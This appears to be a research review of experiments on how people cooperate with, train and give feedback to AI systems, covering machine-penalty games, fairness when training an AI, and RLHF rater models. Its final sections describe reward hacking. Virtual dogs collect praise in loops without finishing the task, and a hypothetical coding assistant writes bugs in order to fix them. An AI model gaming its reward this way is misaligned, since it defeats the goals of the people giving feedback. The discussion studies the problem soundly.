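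Karpus, Shirai and colleagues describe exploitation of AI as absent in Japan, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They pooled the trust game's second movers with the prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation. In Japan, 69% of this group cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The researchers calculated that they had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it was real. Their data do show a smaller gap in Japan than in the United States, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the trust game. Among prisoner's dilemma players who expected cooperation, the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

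On the 0-to-6 scale, Americans who had exploited a cooperative human reported an average guilt of 1.5, and those who had exploited an AI reported 0.7. In Japan, people who had exploited an AI reported 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a human. They were still happy about exploiting an AI, but less so than Americans were (5.1 against 5.7).

Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but these ratings can't establish that. People gave them after learning the outcome, and only those who had defected could report how it felt to exploit a partner, so the comparison left out anyone whom guilt had deterred. The finding that the countries differ more in guilt toward AI than toward humans is also fragile, because its p-value rises from 0.031 to 0.072 after adjustment for age, gender and other traits.

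The researchers offer several possible reasons for the difference. People in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions. They may also worry more about their reputation, even with a machine partner. Or they may be quicker to imagine a human who profits from the AI's success. In that last case, they may differ from Americans in $p$, their belief that someone will get the money, rather than in how they feel about machines.

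Country of residence is also only a rough stand-in for culture. The American data are from 2019 and 2020 and the Japanese data are from the summer of 2021, so the pandemic may have affected the two samples differently. Chinese students in a later experiment cooperated less with some AI agents than with humans, so the contrast is not one between East and West.

### What happens when a bot admits to being a bot

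In a long game, people may cooperate less with a bot because of what it is or because of how it plays. To separate the two causes, *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) gave about half of its 698 participants a false label for their partner and the rest a true one. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

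People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bots and 41% with humans, mostly because cooperation between humans declined over the game. But labeling a partner as a bot reduced cooperation by about 10 percentage points, which was enough to cancel the bots' advantage. People also cooperated less with humans who were labeled as bots. The effect persisted over fifty rounds of play, and it persisted among another 190 participants who were told that people do better if they treat the bot like a human.

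The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whether or not the partner had cooperated so far. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a gap in repeated games but not in one-shot ones. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues don't explain why the gap would take a round to appear.

Their bots also adapted to how people treated them. S++ has an aspiration level, a payoff below which it looks for a new strategy. The level started at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, and fell as the bots played with people. It fell further for bots that had disclosed they were machines, because people defected against them more. A lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Karpus and colleagues warned two years later that machines might learn from people to cooperate less, and something like this had already happened here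 within a single game.

People may need to be fairly sure that they face a machine before they treat it differently. In some of Dvorak's treatments, players couldn't tell whether their partner or ChatGPT had made a decision. Players expected their partners to delegate, and ChatGPT made about 41% of those decisions, yet players behaved much as they did toward known humans. So the penalty may be weaker in records from settings such as online marketplaces, where people are often unsure whether they are dealing with a human or a machine.

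### Agents that people treat like humans

Labeling a partner as human or machine doesn't determine how people will respond. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 students in three Chinese cities play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, exchanging messages before they chose. The partners were either other students or GPT-4 agents with one of three personas. Cooperative agents aimed to assist the human, selfish agents cared only about their own score, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one, with a slight preference for their own.

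Even when students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with other students. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agents and about a full standard deviation less with the selfish ones. The main results were the same in a second setting, where students knew only that they were dealing with "intelligent machines or humans". In this experiment, the agents' behavior mattered more than whether students knew they were machines.

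The cooperative agents kept every promise, and students rated them as more trustworthy and likable than humans but still exploited them. When asked to guess, for a bonus, how other participants had behaved, students were split on whether others would repay the agents' cooperation or take advantage of it. They were much more confident that others would cooperate with the fair agents.

Wang and colleagues argue that the fair agents succeeded partly because they occasionally broke promises, as humans do. Their main evidence is a curve in which human cooperation first rises and then falls as agents break more promises. But the curve pools three kinds of agent that also wrote different messages and reached agreements at different rates. The researchers did not vary promise-breaking alone, so the fair agents may have succeeded for another reason.

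The cooperative persona is the closest of the three to a commercial AI assistant. If the result carries over, records of how people treat a machine that always cooperates may be poor evidence of how they would treat a partner who sometimes acts in its own interest.

A newer model has done better while being almost as obliging. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people in Britain play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing. Both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected, while a lone defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. Participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without any chat, 84% with one chat before the game, and 85% with a chat before every round. Those who chatted before every round with another human cooperated about 8 percentage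 points less than those who did so with GPT-5.2, though by the last three games the difference could have been chance.

Anwar and Georgalos report no machine penalty once people could talk, but this doesn't mean that talking removed one, because they had no pairs of humans who played without chat. Two silent humans might also have cooperated about half the time. Chat helps humans too. In the earlier human experiment that they based their design on, a chat before the game raised cooperation by 53 points, compared with 35 in theirs, although those players received less accurate information about each other's moves. Anwar and Georgalos also ran their treatments at two different universities, which is unlikely to explain a 35-point jump but could matter for a difference of 8.

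The high cooperation rate is also weak evidence of generosity. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in about nine games out of ten or more, and mostly played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. A game lasted five rounds on average. Someone who cooperates with a tit-for-tat player for five rounds earns

$$5 \times 30 = 150$$

while someone who defects throughout earns

$$37 + 4 \times 17 = 105$$

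A purely selfish participant who understood this would cooperate. In the one-shot games where Karpus and colleagues found exploitation, a selfish player earned more by defecting. People may therefore care equally little about a machine's points in both experiments and still treat the machine very differently.

There are hints that the partner's identity still mattered. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the human had nearly always defected first. When participants could chat with their partner before every round, an estimated 40% played tit for tat with humans and none did with GPT-5.2. The most common strategy with GPT-5.2 was to cooperate unconditionally. These estimates are shaky because the two strategies differ only after someone has defected, which was the case in fewer than one in six rounds with GPT-5.2 when chat was available.

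### One machine among several people

In the studies so far, each person faced a single partner. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put one bot in a group with three humans for ten rounds of a public goods game. They labeled the bot as either a human or an AI. In the final sample of 236 people, the label made almost no difference. Contributions were 0.4 tokens out of 100 lower in the AI condition, and a statistical test ruled out differences larger than 5 tokens in either direction. Participants also cooperated at similar rates in both conditions in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

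One reason for caution is that the bot's behavior made no significant difference to what people gave either, even though some bots contributed everything and others nothing. Participants saw only the group's total contribution, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done and may have paid it little attention, whatever its label. The analysis also doesn't account for members of a group influencing one another, so the true margin of error is probably wider than reported.

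Mutzner and colleagues suggest two explanations: participants saw only totals, and humans were in the majority. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, by Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), reports an experiment that favors the second. In it, 1,988 Americans played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 tokens per round. In the baseline condition, they too saw only totals. Compared with people who believed that all three partners were human, people who believed that all three were machines contributed 2.4 to 4.0 tokens less per round, but people who believed that only one or two were machines contributed just as much.

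Simple altruism doesn't predict this. In that game, each token a person contributes costs them 0.6 tokens overall and gives every partner 0.4. For someone who cares only about human partners, contributing to a group with $k$ human partners is worthwhile if

$$w > \frac{0.6}{0.4k}$$

The threshold is 0.5 with three human partners, 0.75 with two and 1.5 with one. If people were adding up what each partner would receive, contributions should fall as machines replace people, and fall sharply when only one other human is left. They didn't, which suggests that people were following a norm about how to behave in a group containing other humans. This comparison was exploratory and combined the groups with one machine and those with two, so it needs repeating.

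### Rewards and punishments

Makovi and colleagues mainly tested whether incentives could close the gap. All the players were human, but the researchers told some groups that their partners were machines. In most conditions, participants could see what each partner had contributed. In some, they could also pay 4 tokens to reward a partner with 12 or to take 12 away.

| What participants could do after each round | Gap in contributions, in tokens (95% interval) |
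|---|---|
| See the group's total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each partner's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| Reward partners | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Punish partners | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Reward or punish partners | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards alone or punishments alone raised contributions to both kinds of group but left a gap between them. When both tools were available, the researchers found no credible gap. People with supposed machine partners contributed 1.8 tokens more with both tools than with only one. People with human partners contributed about 1 token less, though this could be chance, so some of the narrowing may have come from people cooperating less with other humans.

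The advantage of combining rewards and punishment over punishment alone is uncertain. The middle of the range is 2.6 tokens for punishment and 0.4 for the combination, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives this 2.2-token difference a margin of error that just includes zero. The combination's advantage over rewards alone is clearer.

Participants used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish. The threat of punishment may have mattered more than punishment itself. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines tended to contribute less in the next round, as if checking whether they could earn the same rewards while giving less. They didn't do this with humans, or with machines once punishment was possible. The researchers noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and they present it as a possible explanation.

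The "machines" in the experiment were disguised humans, so bad play by machines can't explain why people cooperated less. But everyone in a "machine" group had been falsely told that the others were machines. If each person started out slightly less generous, all of them would see lower contributions and might cut their own in response. The gap over 20 rounds may therefore be larger than the initial difference in attitude that caused it.

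Someone who contributes to earn a reward or avoid a fine may care no more about the machine than before. People also rewarded supposed machines less often than humans, at 47% of opportunities compared with 73% when only rewards were available. When both rewards and fines were available, the gap in contributions disappeared, but people still rewarded supposed machines at 31% of opportunities and humans at 46%.

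### Why a fixed correction would fail

Adjusting for a machine penalty measured in one population can make estimates for another less accurate. Suppose designers have data on how people treat machines and want to estimate how the same people would treat humans, so they measure the penalty once and adjust all later data by that amount. In the American trust game, the odds of repaying a human were about 5.8 times the odds of repaying an AI. Applying this ratio to the Japanese second movers, 56% of whom repaid an AI, would predict that 88% would repay a human. The actual figure was 66%, so the adjustment would increase the error from 10 percentage points to 22.

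A better correction would have to depend on the situation, including whether people think someone receives the machine's earnings, how the machine behaves, and whether they will meet it again. Ordinary interaction data includes some of this, such as the number of rounds or the machine's earlier moves, but usually not what people believe about the money.

The absence of a gap can also mislead designers. In a game where cooperation was profitable, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in about 85% of rounds when they could chat. A system that attributed this to generosity would overestimate $w$ and might then predict that the same people would give up money for a stranger they would never meet again.

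## Experiments in which people know their choices will train a machine

How people treat a machine can also depend on what they think it will learn from them. In what they believed was the first such comparison, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, compared people who knew that an AI would learn from their choices with people who didn't. Those who knew gave up money to reject unfair offers. Their choices shifted toward fairness, unlike the selfishness that people often show toward machine partners.

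### Small sacrifices to teach an AI

Every participant in the experiment played the responder in the ultimatum game. Over 24 rounds, they accepted or rejected proposals for dividing $10. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from people in a separate experiment. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything up to $3 as unfair.

The researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI, and that they would face this AI in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, these people saw a reminder, a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI." The 103 people in the control group knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

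Trainers rejected more unfair offers than controls did, while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The difference for unfair offers was fairly small, roughly 0.36 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistics.

Participants gave up very little money by rejecting unfair offers. They were paid 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost an average of 5 cents compared with someone who accepted them all. Rejecting unfair offers might even have increased their total earnings, because the follow-up session paid 15%. An AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 would earn the participant 45 cents more in the round that counted.

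Whether the proposer was a human or an AI made no significant difference. Sanfey and colleagues had found that people tolerated more unfairness from a computer, and Torta and colleagues had found the reverse. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their proposers, shown only as silhouettes in an online task, may not have provoked much emotion. The webcam reminder also appeared in rounds with human proposers, so knowing about the training may affect records of how people treat both each other and machines.

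### Training an AI that only other people will meet

If trainers rejected unfair offers to get better offers later, they should stop rejecting them when they have nothing to gain. A second experiment tested this by comparing 127 people who would encounter the AI they trained, 107 who knew that only other participants would encounter it, and 101 controls.

Both groups of trainers rejected more unfair offers than controls did, by about 0.6 standard deviations for people training the AI for themselves and 0.7 for people training it for others. The two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Unlike in the earlier experiment, trainers also rejected more $4 offers than controls did. The measured effects were larger than in that experiment, but the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance.

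Self-interest could still have influenced trainers indirectly, if they made the AI fair for others in the hope that others would do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues propose testing this by running the experiment without a follow-up session. They also suspect that larger sums would weaken the effect, since other research finds that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake.

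Participants also had to guess how the AI would learn. An AI whose goal is to maximize its own earnings would raise its offers after enough rejections, but one whose goal is to minimize the participant's earnings might learn quite different behavior from the same data. Treiman and colleagues expect people to become more punitive if they know the AI's goal is to maximize its own earnings.

A learning system could badly misread these rejections. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. Suppose the system assumes that people care only about their own payoff and, with an altruism weight $w$, the other person's payoff. Accepting is then worth $2 + 8w$, and rejecting is worth 0. Leaving random error aside, a person would reject only if $w$ were below −0.25, so the system would infer that the person likes to see others lose money, even if the person rejected the offer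 to make AI fairer.

A better human model would include a dislike of getting less than the other player. Suppose each dollar of disadvantage bothers a person as much as losing $f$ dollars. Accepting $2 leaves them $6 behind, so it is worth

$$2 - 6f$$

With $f = 0.2$, accepting is better than rejecting by 0.8, and the standard choice formula (with $\beta = 1$) predicts that the person accepts 69% of the time. Suppose they also think that teaching the AI a lesson by rejecting is worth a dollar. Accepting is then worse than rejecting by 0.2, and they accept only 45% of the time. A system that doesn't model this motive can fit the 45% only by raising $f$ to about 0.37, nearly twice its true value.

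### The behavior outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their behavior to train AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit directly. When the researchers later invited participants to repeat the task and told them that no AI would learn from their responses, those who had previously trained an AI kept up their changed behavior.

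Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit. That is plausible, but people may also have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers, or may not have believed that the training was over. Any of these explanations would be a problem for designers who want a calibration set, a smaller set of choices made under better-understood conditions that can correct a larger one, because telling people that no AI will be trained on their answers may not restore their ordinary behavior if they have trained one before.

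The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives or strategies. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Wouter Kool, the psychologist on the team, says the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. "They may not really be thinking about the future consequences," Kool says. On this view, participants weren't trying to teach the AI anything, and mentioning training made unfairness bother them more. In the example above, that would mean a higher $f$ and no separate value for the lesson. A designer who subtracted the value of a lesson would be right only if participants meant to teach, but their choices could be the same either way.

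### Rejecting offers when acceptance pays twice

To learn more about motives, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three experiments in which the AI would respond to proposals in the follow-up session instead of making them (*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*). Some participants trained an AI that would respond to their own proposals, and others trained one that would respond to other people's.

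This reverses the incentive for anyone who will later make proposals to the AI they trained. They can offer $2 and keep $8 if the AI learns to accept $2, but can keep only $5 if it learns to reject anything less than $5. Accepting a $2 offer during training therefore earns $2 immediately and may be worth another $3 later, while rejecting it forfeits both. These amounts are before conversion to actual payments.

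Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. In the 2023 experiments, a self-interested person could have rejected low offers to gain more later, but here such a person would do better to accept them, so the rejections are hard to explain as calculated self-interest.

Treiman and colleagues take the result to mean that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. This is less certain, because a person could think carefully, decide that an AI ought to stand up to stingy proposers, and reject low offers for that reason. The design separates fairness from earnings but not deliberation from intuition. Some participants may also not have realized that a tougher AI would cost them money later.

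### Few people read the notice

In the 2023 experiments, trainers saw a reminder in every round. Outside the laboratory, people usually learn from a notice they can skip that their data will train an AI. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) studied this situation by varying whether participants in an ultimatum game could opt into AI training, and whether they could choose to read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

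Most people opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, detailed disclosures produced about the same reading times and changes in behavior as brief ones.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that a disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. But people who choose to read about AI training may already care more about fairness, so part of the difference between readers and non-readers could have existed before anyone saw the information. Comparing everyone who had the option to read with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, although including the many non-readers would shrink the measured effect.

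If the finding holds for commercial systems, knowing about training may have little effect on most interaction data, because most users never open the notice. The effect would appear mostly among users who do open it, and a log of choices wouldn't normally show which users those are. The effect could be stronger among paid labelers, whose job is to produce training data, but these experiments didn't study them.

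People who object to training can also withhold their data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, studied how contributors to the photo-sharing site Unsplash reacted when their work became training data for commercial AI. They point out that creators can limit access to their existing work, change what kind of new work they make, or stop creating altogether. An ultimatum game allows none of these reactions, so it may miss some of the ways a dataset changes when people know it will be used for training.

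### Dictators who might end up as receivers

In the ultimatum experiments, trainers received unfair offers. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, studied people who could treat others unfairly. They recruited 322 students in Frankfurt and put them in pairs. Both members of each pair earned points through tedious tasks, and then one of them, the dictator, made 30 choices between two ways of allocating points. A machine-learning algorithm used these choices to predict the dictator's choice in a 31st game, and its prediction determined both players' payoffs in that game. The researchers also paid out one of the first 30 choices, picked at random, at one euro per 100 points.

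Everyone knew from the start that the dictator's choices would train the algorithm. The five conditions differed in whom the algorithm would decide for and how its later decisions would affect the current pair's pay. The table shows how often dictators chose the selfish option when it paid them more and the receiver less than the alternative. Klockmann and colleagues also estimated the weight dictators put on the receiver's payoff, as a share $s$ of the total weight on both payoffs, separately for when the dictator was ahead of the receiver and when the dictator was behind. This share converts to the altruism weight as $w = s/(1-s)$.

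| Whom the algorithm decides for, and who gets paid | Selfish choices | $w$ when ahead | $w$ when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current pair only | 66% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Also a future pair | 68% | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Also a future pair; the dictator later receives half of what the future dictator gets | 73% | 0.52 | −0.04 |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of receiving half of the future receiver's payoff instead | 48% | 1.02 | 0.33 |
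| The current pair only, with a 50% chance that the algorithm's payoffs are swapped | 58% | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Dictators didn't become significantly less selfish when they learned that their choices would also affect strangers in the future. Nor did they change significantly when they could profit from a selfish algorithm a second time. But when they might receive a share of the future receiver's payoff instead of the future dictator's, selfish choices fell from 73% to 48%. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

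Financial self-interest explains only a little of the increase in $w$. The possible swap gave even a purely selfish dictator some reason to care about the receiver's points, equivalent to a $w$ of about 0.11, but $w$ actually rose by 0.50 when dictators were ahead and by 0.37 when they were behind. Klockmann and colleagues compare the situation to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it.

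They conclude that training an algorithm makes people feel responsible for future generations only if they could be harmed themselves. The evidence for the "only if" is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the swap. The first two conditions had 34 dictators each, and the difference between them in selfish choices across all 30 games could plausibly be anywhere from a drop of 7 percentage points to a rise of 9. How much the future pair mattered once a swap was possible is also uncertain. Selfish choices were 10 points lower with a future pair than without one, but that result is only borderline after the correction.

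This result differs from that of Treiman's second experiment, in which people gave up money to train an AI that only others would meet, but the two experiments made different comparisons. Treiman's controls knew nothing about training, whereas all of Klockmann's dictators trained an algorithm, so Klockmann's experiment can't show how knowing about the training affects behavior by itself. Treiman's participants were responders, who protect people in their own position when they teach an AI to be fair, while a dictator who does so benefits the recipients. Fairness also cost more in Klockmann's experiment, where the Frankfurt students earned €13 on average and the stakes in each choice were larger than a few cents.

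The dictators' timing also gives some reason to doubt that fairness toward a learning machine is a quick reflex. Those whose future payoffs might be swapped made fairer choices and took longer over them, about 14 seconds per choice compared with 10 seconds for those whose position was certain. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, though, and slower choices may only reflect a harder problem.

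### One teacher among many

A companion study comes closer to how commercial systems learn, since most of them combine data from many people. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used the same 30 games but varied how much of the training data each dictator supplied. Some dictators trained the algorithm alone, some shared the training equally with one other dictator, and some supplied 1% of the data alongside 99 others.

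Dictators made significantly more selfish choices when they shared the training, even with just one other person. The reason could be financial, since a dictator who supplies 1% of the data has almost no influence on the algorithm's decision and so may try to earn more from the choices they still control. To check this, the researchers added a group who were the sole trainers of an algorithm that decided only for another pair. These dictators had no financial stake in the algorithm's decision either, but they behaved about as unselfishly as those who trained an algorithm for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people felt less responsible when others contributed too, and used this as an excuse to be selfish.

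If so, training awareness may increase fairness less in practice than it did in the ultimatum experiments. A user who picks one of two chatbot answers supplies far less than 1% of the data, whereas Treiman's participants may have imagined an AI that learned mostly from them. However, Klockmann and colleagues didn't include dictators who trained nothing, so their results can't show whether one trainer among a hundred is fairer or more selfish than someone who isn't training an AI. The two Frankfurt studies also use the same 34 dictators as their baseline, so if those students were unusual, both sets of comparisons would be affected.

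### Guessing what the machine wants to see

People also change their behavior when a machine evaluates them, even if they aren't trying to teach it anything. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly on job and college applications. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI rather than a human would assess them. In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The averages were 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI.

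The shift depended on what people thought the AI would reward. When Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and they presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

Applicants want a good result for themselves, whereas many of Treiman's trainers gave up money when training an AI they would never encounter. But both kinds of experiment suggest that beliefs about the machine can change behavior even when the machine does nothing. In an exploratory analysis, people facing an AI assessor put less emphasis on ethical and social considerations than people facing a human one, so being watched by an AI doesn't always make people emphasize fairness.

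### Two biases in opposite directions

Dealing with a machine and teaching one can bias the same data in opposite directions. Suppose a person's dislike of disadvantage, $f$, is 0.3 when the proposer is human and 0.2 when it is a computer, as the results of Sanfey and colleagues would suggest. The person then accepts an offer of \$2 about 55% of the time from a human and 69% of the time from a computer. The last column of the table below shows what a system would infer from choices toward the computer if it ignored the value of teaching.

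| Value the person puts on teaching the computer | Accepts the computer's $2 | Estimated $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| $0, for example because they skipped the notice | 69% | 0.20 |
| $0.60 | 55% | 0.30 |
| $1 | 45% | 0.37 |

In the middle row, the two biases cancel and the system gets the right value for human proposers by luck. In the other rows, it overestimates or underestimates the person's tolerance of unfairness. Correcting only for the way people treat machines would worsen the estimate in the last row by pushing $f$ even higher.

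The idea that these two biases oppose each other is an inference from separate experiments. Treiman's 2023 experiment varied both the kind of proposer and whether people knew they were training a machine, but only the knowledge of training had a significant effect, so it didn't show the biases opposing each other. The biases may also affect different decisions, so a person could share too little with a machine and still insist that it share fairly. The machine penalty is largest when people decide whether to repay a partner that has already cooperated, whereas Treiman's trainers decided which offers to accept.

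People do not always use their influence to teach fairness. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately trained it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

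## Experiments on how people give feedback to a learning machine

Most training feedback is a judgment rather than a decision about sharing, and learning algorithms rely on assumptions about what that judgment means. Roboticists and psychologists have tested some of these assumptions by having people train robots and virtual animals with praise and punishment. These experiments are closer to RLHF than experiments on sharing are, because people give the feedback deliberately and expect the learner to improve from it.

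Standard reinforcement learning treats a reward as an evaluation of what the learner has just done. In 2008 Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal reported that people teaching a simulated robot also used rewards to encourage it and to guide what it did next. Suppose someone praises a robot for facing the right cupboard, hoping that it will open the door. An algorithm that treats the praise only as an evaluation learns just that facing the cupboard is good. When Thomaz and Breazeal added a separate button for encouragement, people used rewards less for that purpose.

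### The same step, praised or punished

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether feedback depends on how well the learner is already doing. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, they set a slider that ranged from punishments such as a mild electric shock to rewards such as treats. The researchers coded the slider settings from −50 to 50.

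For two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The median feedback for the dog's first step in that round was 24 for previously bad dogs, −23.5 for alright dogs and −18 for good dogs. People tended to reward the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior and punish it otherwise. The difference between the bad dogs and the others is well supported, but the evidence that feedback for the bad dogs was positive is weaker, because that result was significant only on a one-tailed test.

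MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function, which compares an action with the learner's usual behavior:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carrying on as usual, and $V(s)$ is the value of behaving as usual from the start. If crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10, the detour has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares and −4 for one that always takes the shortest route.

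The advantage is zero for a dog that always takes the detour, but participants punished those dogs about as much as the good ones. They may have been judging the dog against the progress they expected by the third round. The advantage function explains why people treated bad and good dogs differently, but it doesn't fully describe how they gave feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues still built a learning algorithm on it and used the algorithm to teach a physical robot five behaviors.

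### How praise can teach mistakes

People may use rewards as incentives for good behavior or as messages about which actions are right. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) distinguished between these uses by looking for loops in people's feedback that a reward-seeking learner could exploit.

A small example shows the problem. A dog stands on a garden path, one step from the house and one step from a flowerbed. Its owner scolds it for entering the flowerbed (−0.5), praises it for coming back out (+1) and praises it for entering the house (+1), which ends the walk. As messages, these are perfectly clear. But suppose the dog has up to ten moves and wants only to collect as much reward as possible. Going straight home earns 1. Stepping into the flowerbed and back out four times, then going home, earns

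$$4 \times (-0.5 + 1) + 1 = 3$$

The owner has praised each improvement and so taught the dog to make mistakes it can correct. The dog gains from repeating the loop whenever the praise for recovering exceeds the punishment for the mistake. A scolding worth −1 would remove the gain, and so would withholding praise for leaving the flowerbed.

In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 39 people gave feedback on every possible move in a small garden, with a different virtual dog making each move. The feedback from 36 of them contained at least one loop of moves that would earn a dog more reward than punishment. To weigh treats against shocks, the researchers used participants' answers about which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would like, rather than their own view.

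People praised less as a dog improved, which fits the results of MacGlashan and colleagues. Ho and colleagues tracked the feedback for one six-step loop through the garden, counting a treat as 1 and praise as 0.5. The total was 1.20 when people judged isolated moves, 0.67 after a dog had performed perfectly for two days of the game, and 0.19 after seven, which was no longer clearly above zero. But people went on praising correct steps, so other loops may still have had a positive total.

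To test whether teachers change tactics when a learner exploits their praise, the researchers had 180 people train one of six learning algorithms for ten days of the game. Two of the algorithms treated feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct, and people taught them the whole task. The other four maximized reward. They learned to stay on the path, but then often walked back and forth along it, collecting praise without entering the house. People didn't reduce their praise in response.

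All six algorithms learned the task from simulated teachers who rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong turns. Among the reward maximizers, those that planned ahead were harder for people to train than those that learned by trial and error, so a more capable learner made the problem worse.

The experiments show clearly that people don't design feedback as a system of incentives, but it is less clear what they do mean by it. In the first experiment, 15 people broadly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the message theory predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither theory predicted. People also taught a virtual four-year-old in much the same way as a virtual dog, so their way of giving feedback seems to be a general habit of teaching and not a reaction to machines.

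A similar problem could arise with language models that work through long tasks. If a user gave a thumbs-up whenever a coding assistant fixed one of its own bugs, and developers rewarded the assistant for its total number of thumbs-up, it could get more reward by writing bugs and fixing them than by writing correct code the first time. The dog experiments don't show that any commercial system has learned to do this.

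### Getting raters to fit the formula

Asking raters to compare answers instead of scoring them avoids part of the problem. A rater who expects more as the model improves will later give the same answer a lower score. In a comparison, the higher expectation lowers both answers' scores equally, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between them.

Raters who compare longer stretches of behavior still have to decide what makes one stretch better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a game in which a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Raters learned these rules, watched pairs of short paths and chose one from each pair.

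Suppose path A goes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −1, while path B goes three moves toward the destination and picks up none, for a total of −3. Most algorithms assume that people choose by partial return, the points earned within the path. On that assumption, 88% of raters should pick A, which scores 2 points higher. But A leaves the vehicle six moves farther from the destination than B does. Raters who take this into account judge by regret, meaning how much a path loses compared with the best possible decisions. By that measure B is better by 4 points, and 98% of raters should pick it. If raters judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, it will infer that they dislike coins, because the coins are the only difference in points between the two paths.

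When raters' choices don't match an algorithm's assumption about them, researchers usually change the assumption, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change the choices.

| What the researchers changed | Raters per group | Choices moved toward partial return | Choices moved toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained raters to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
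| Trained raters, then tested them in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game that involved chance, a wording meant to encourage a third rule significantly moved choices toward regret instead.

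Choices that fit the formula better usually produced a better reward model, but raters trained to use partial return followed it closely and still produced a worse reward model than untrained raters did. The groups were also small. The statistical tests treated each choice as a separate observation, so 50 choices from each of ten people counted as about 500 observations, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

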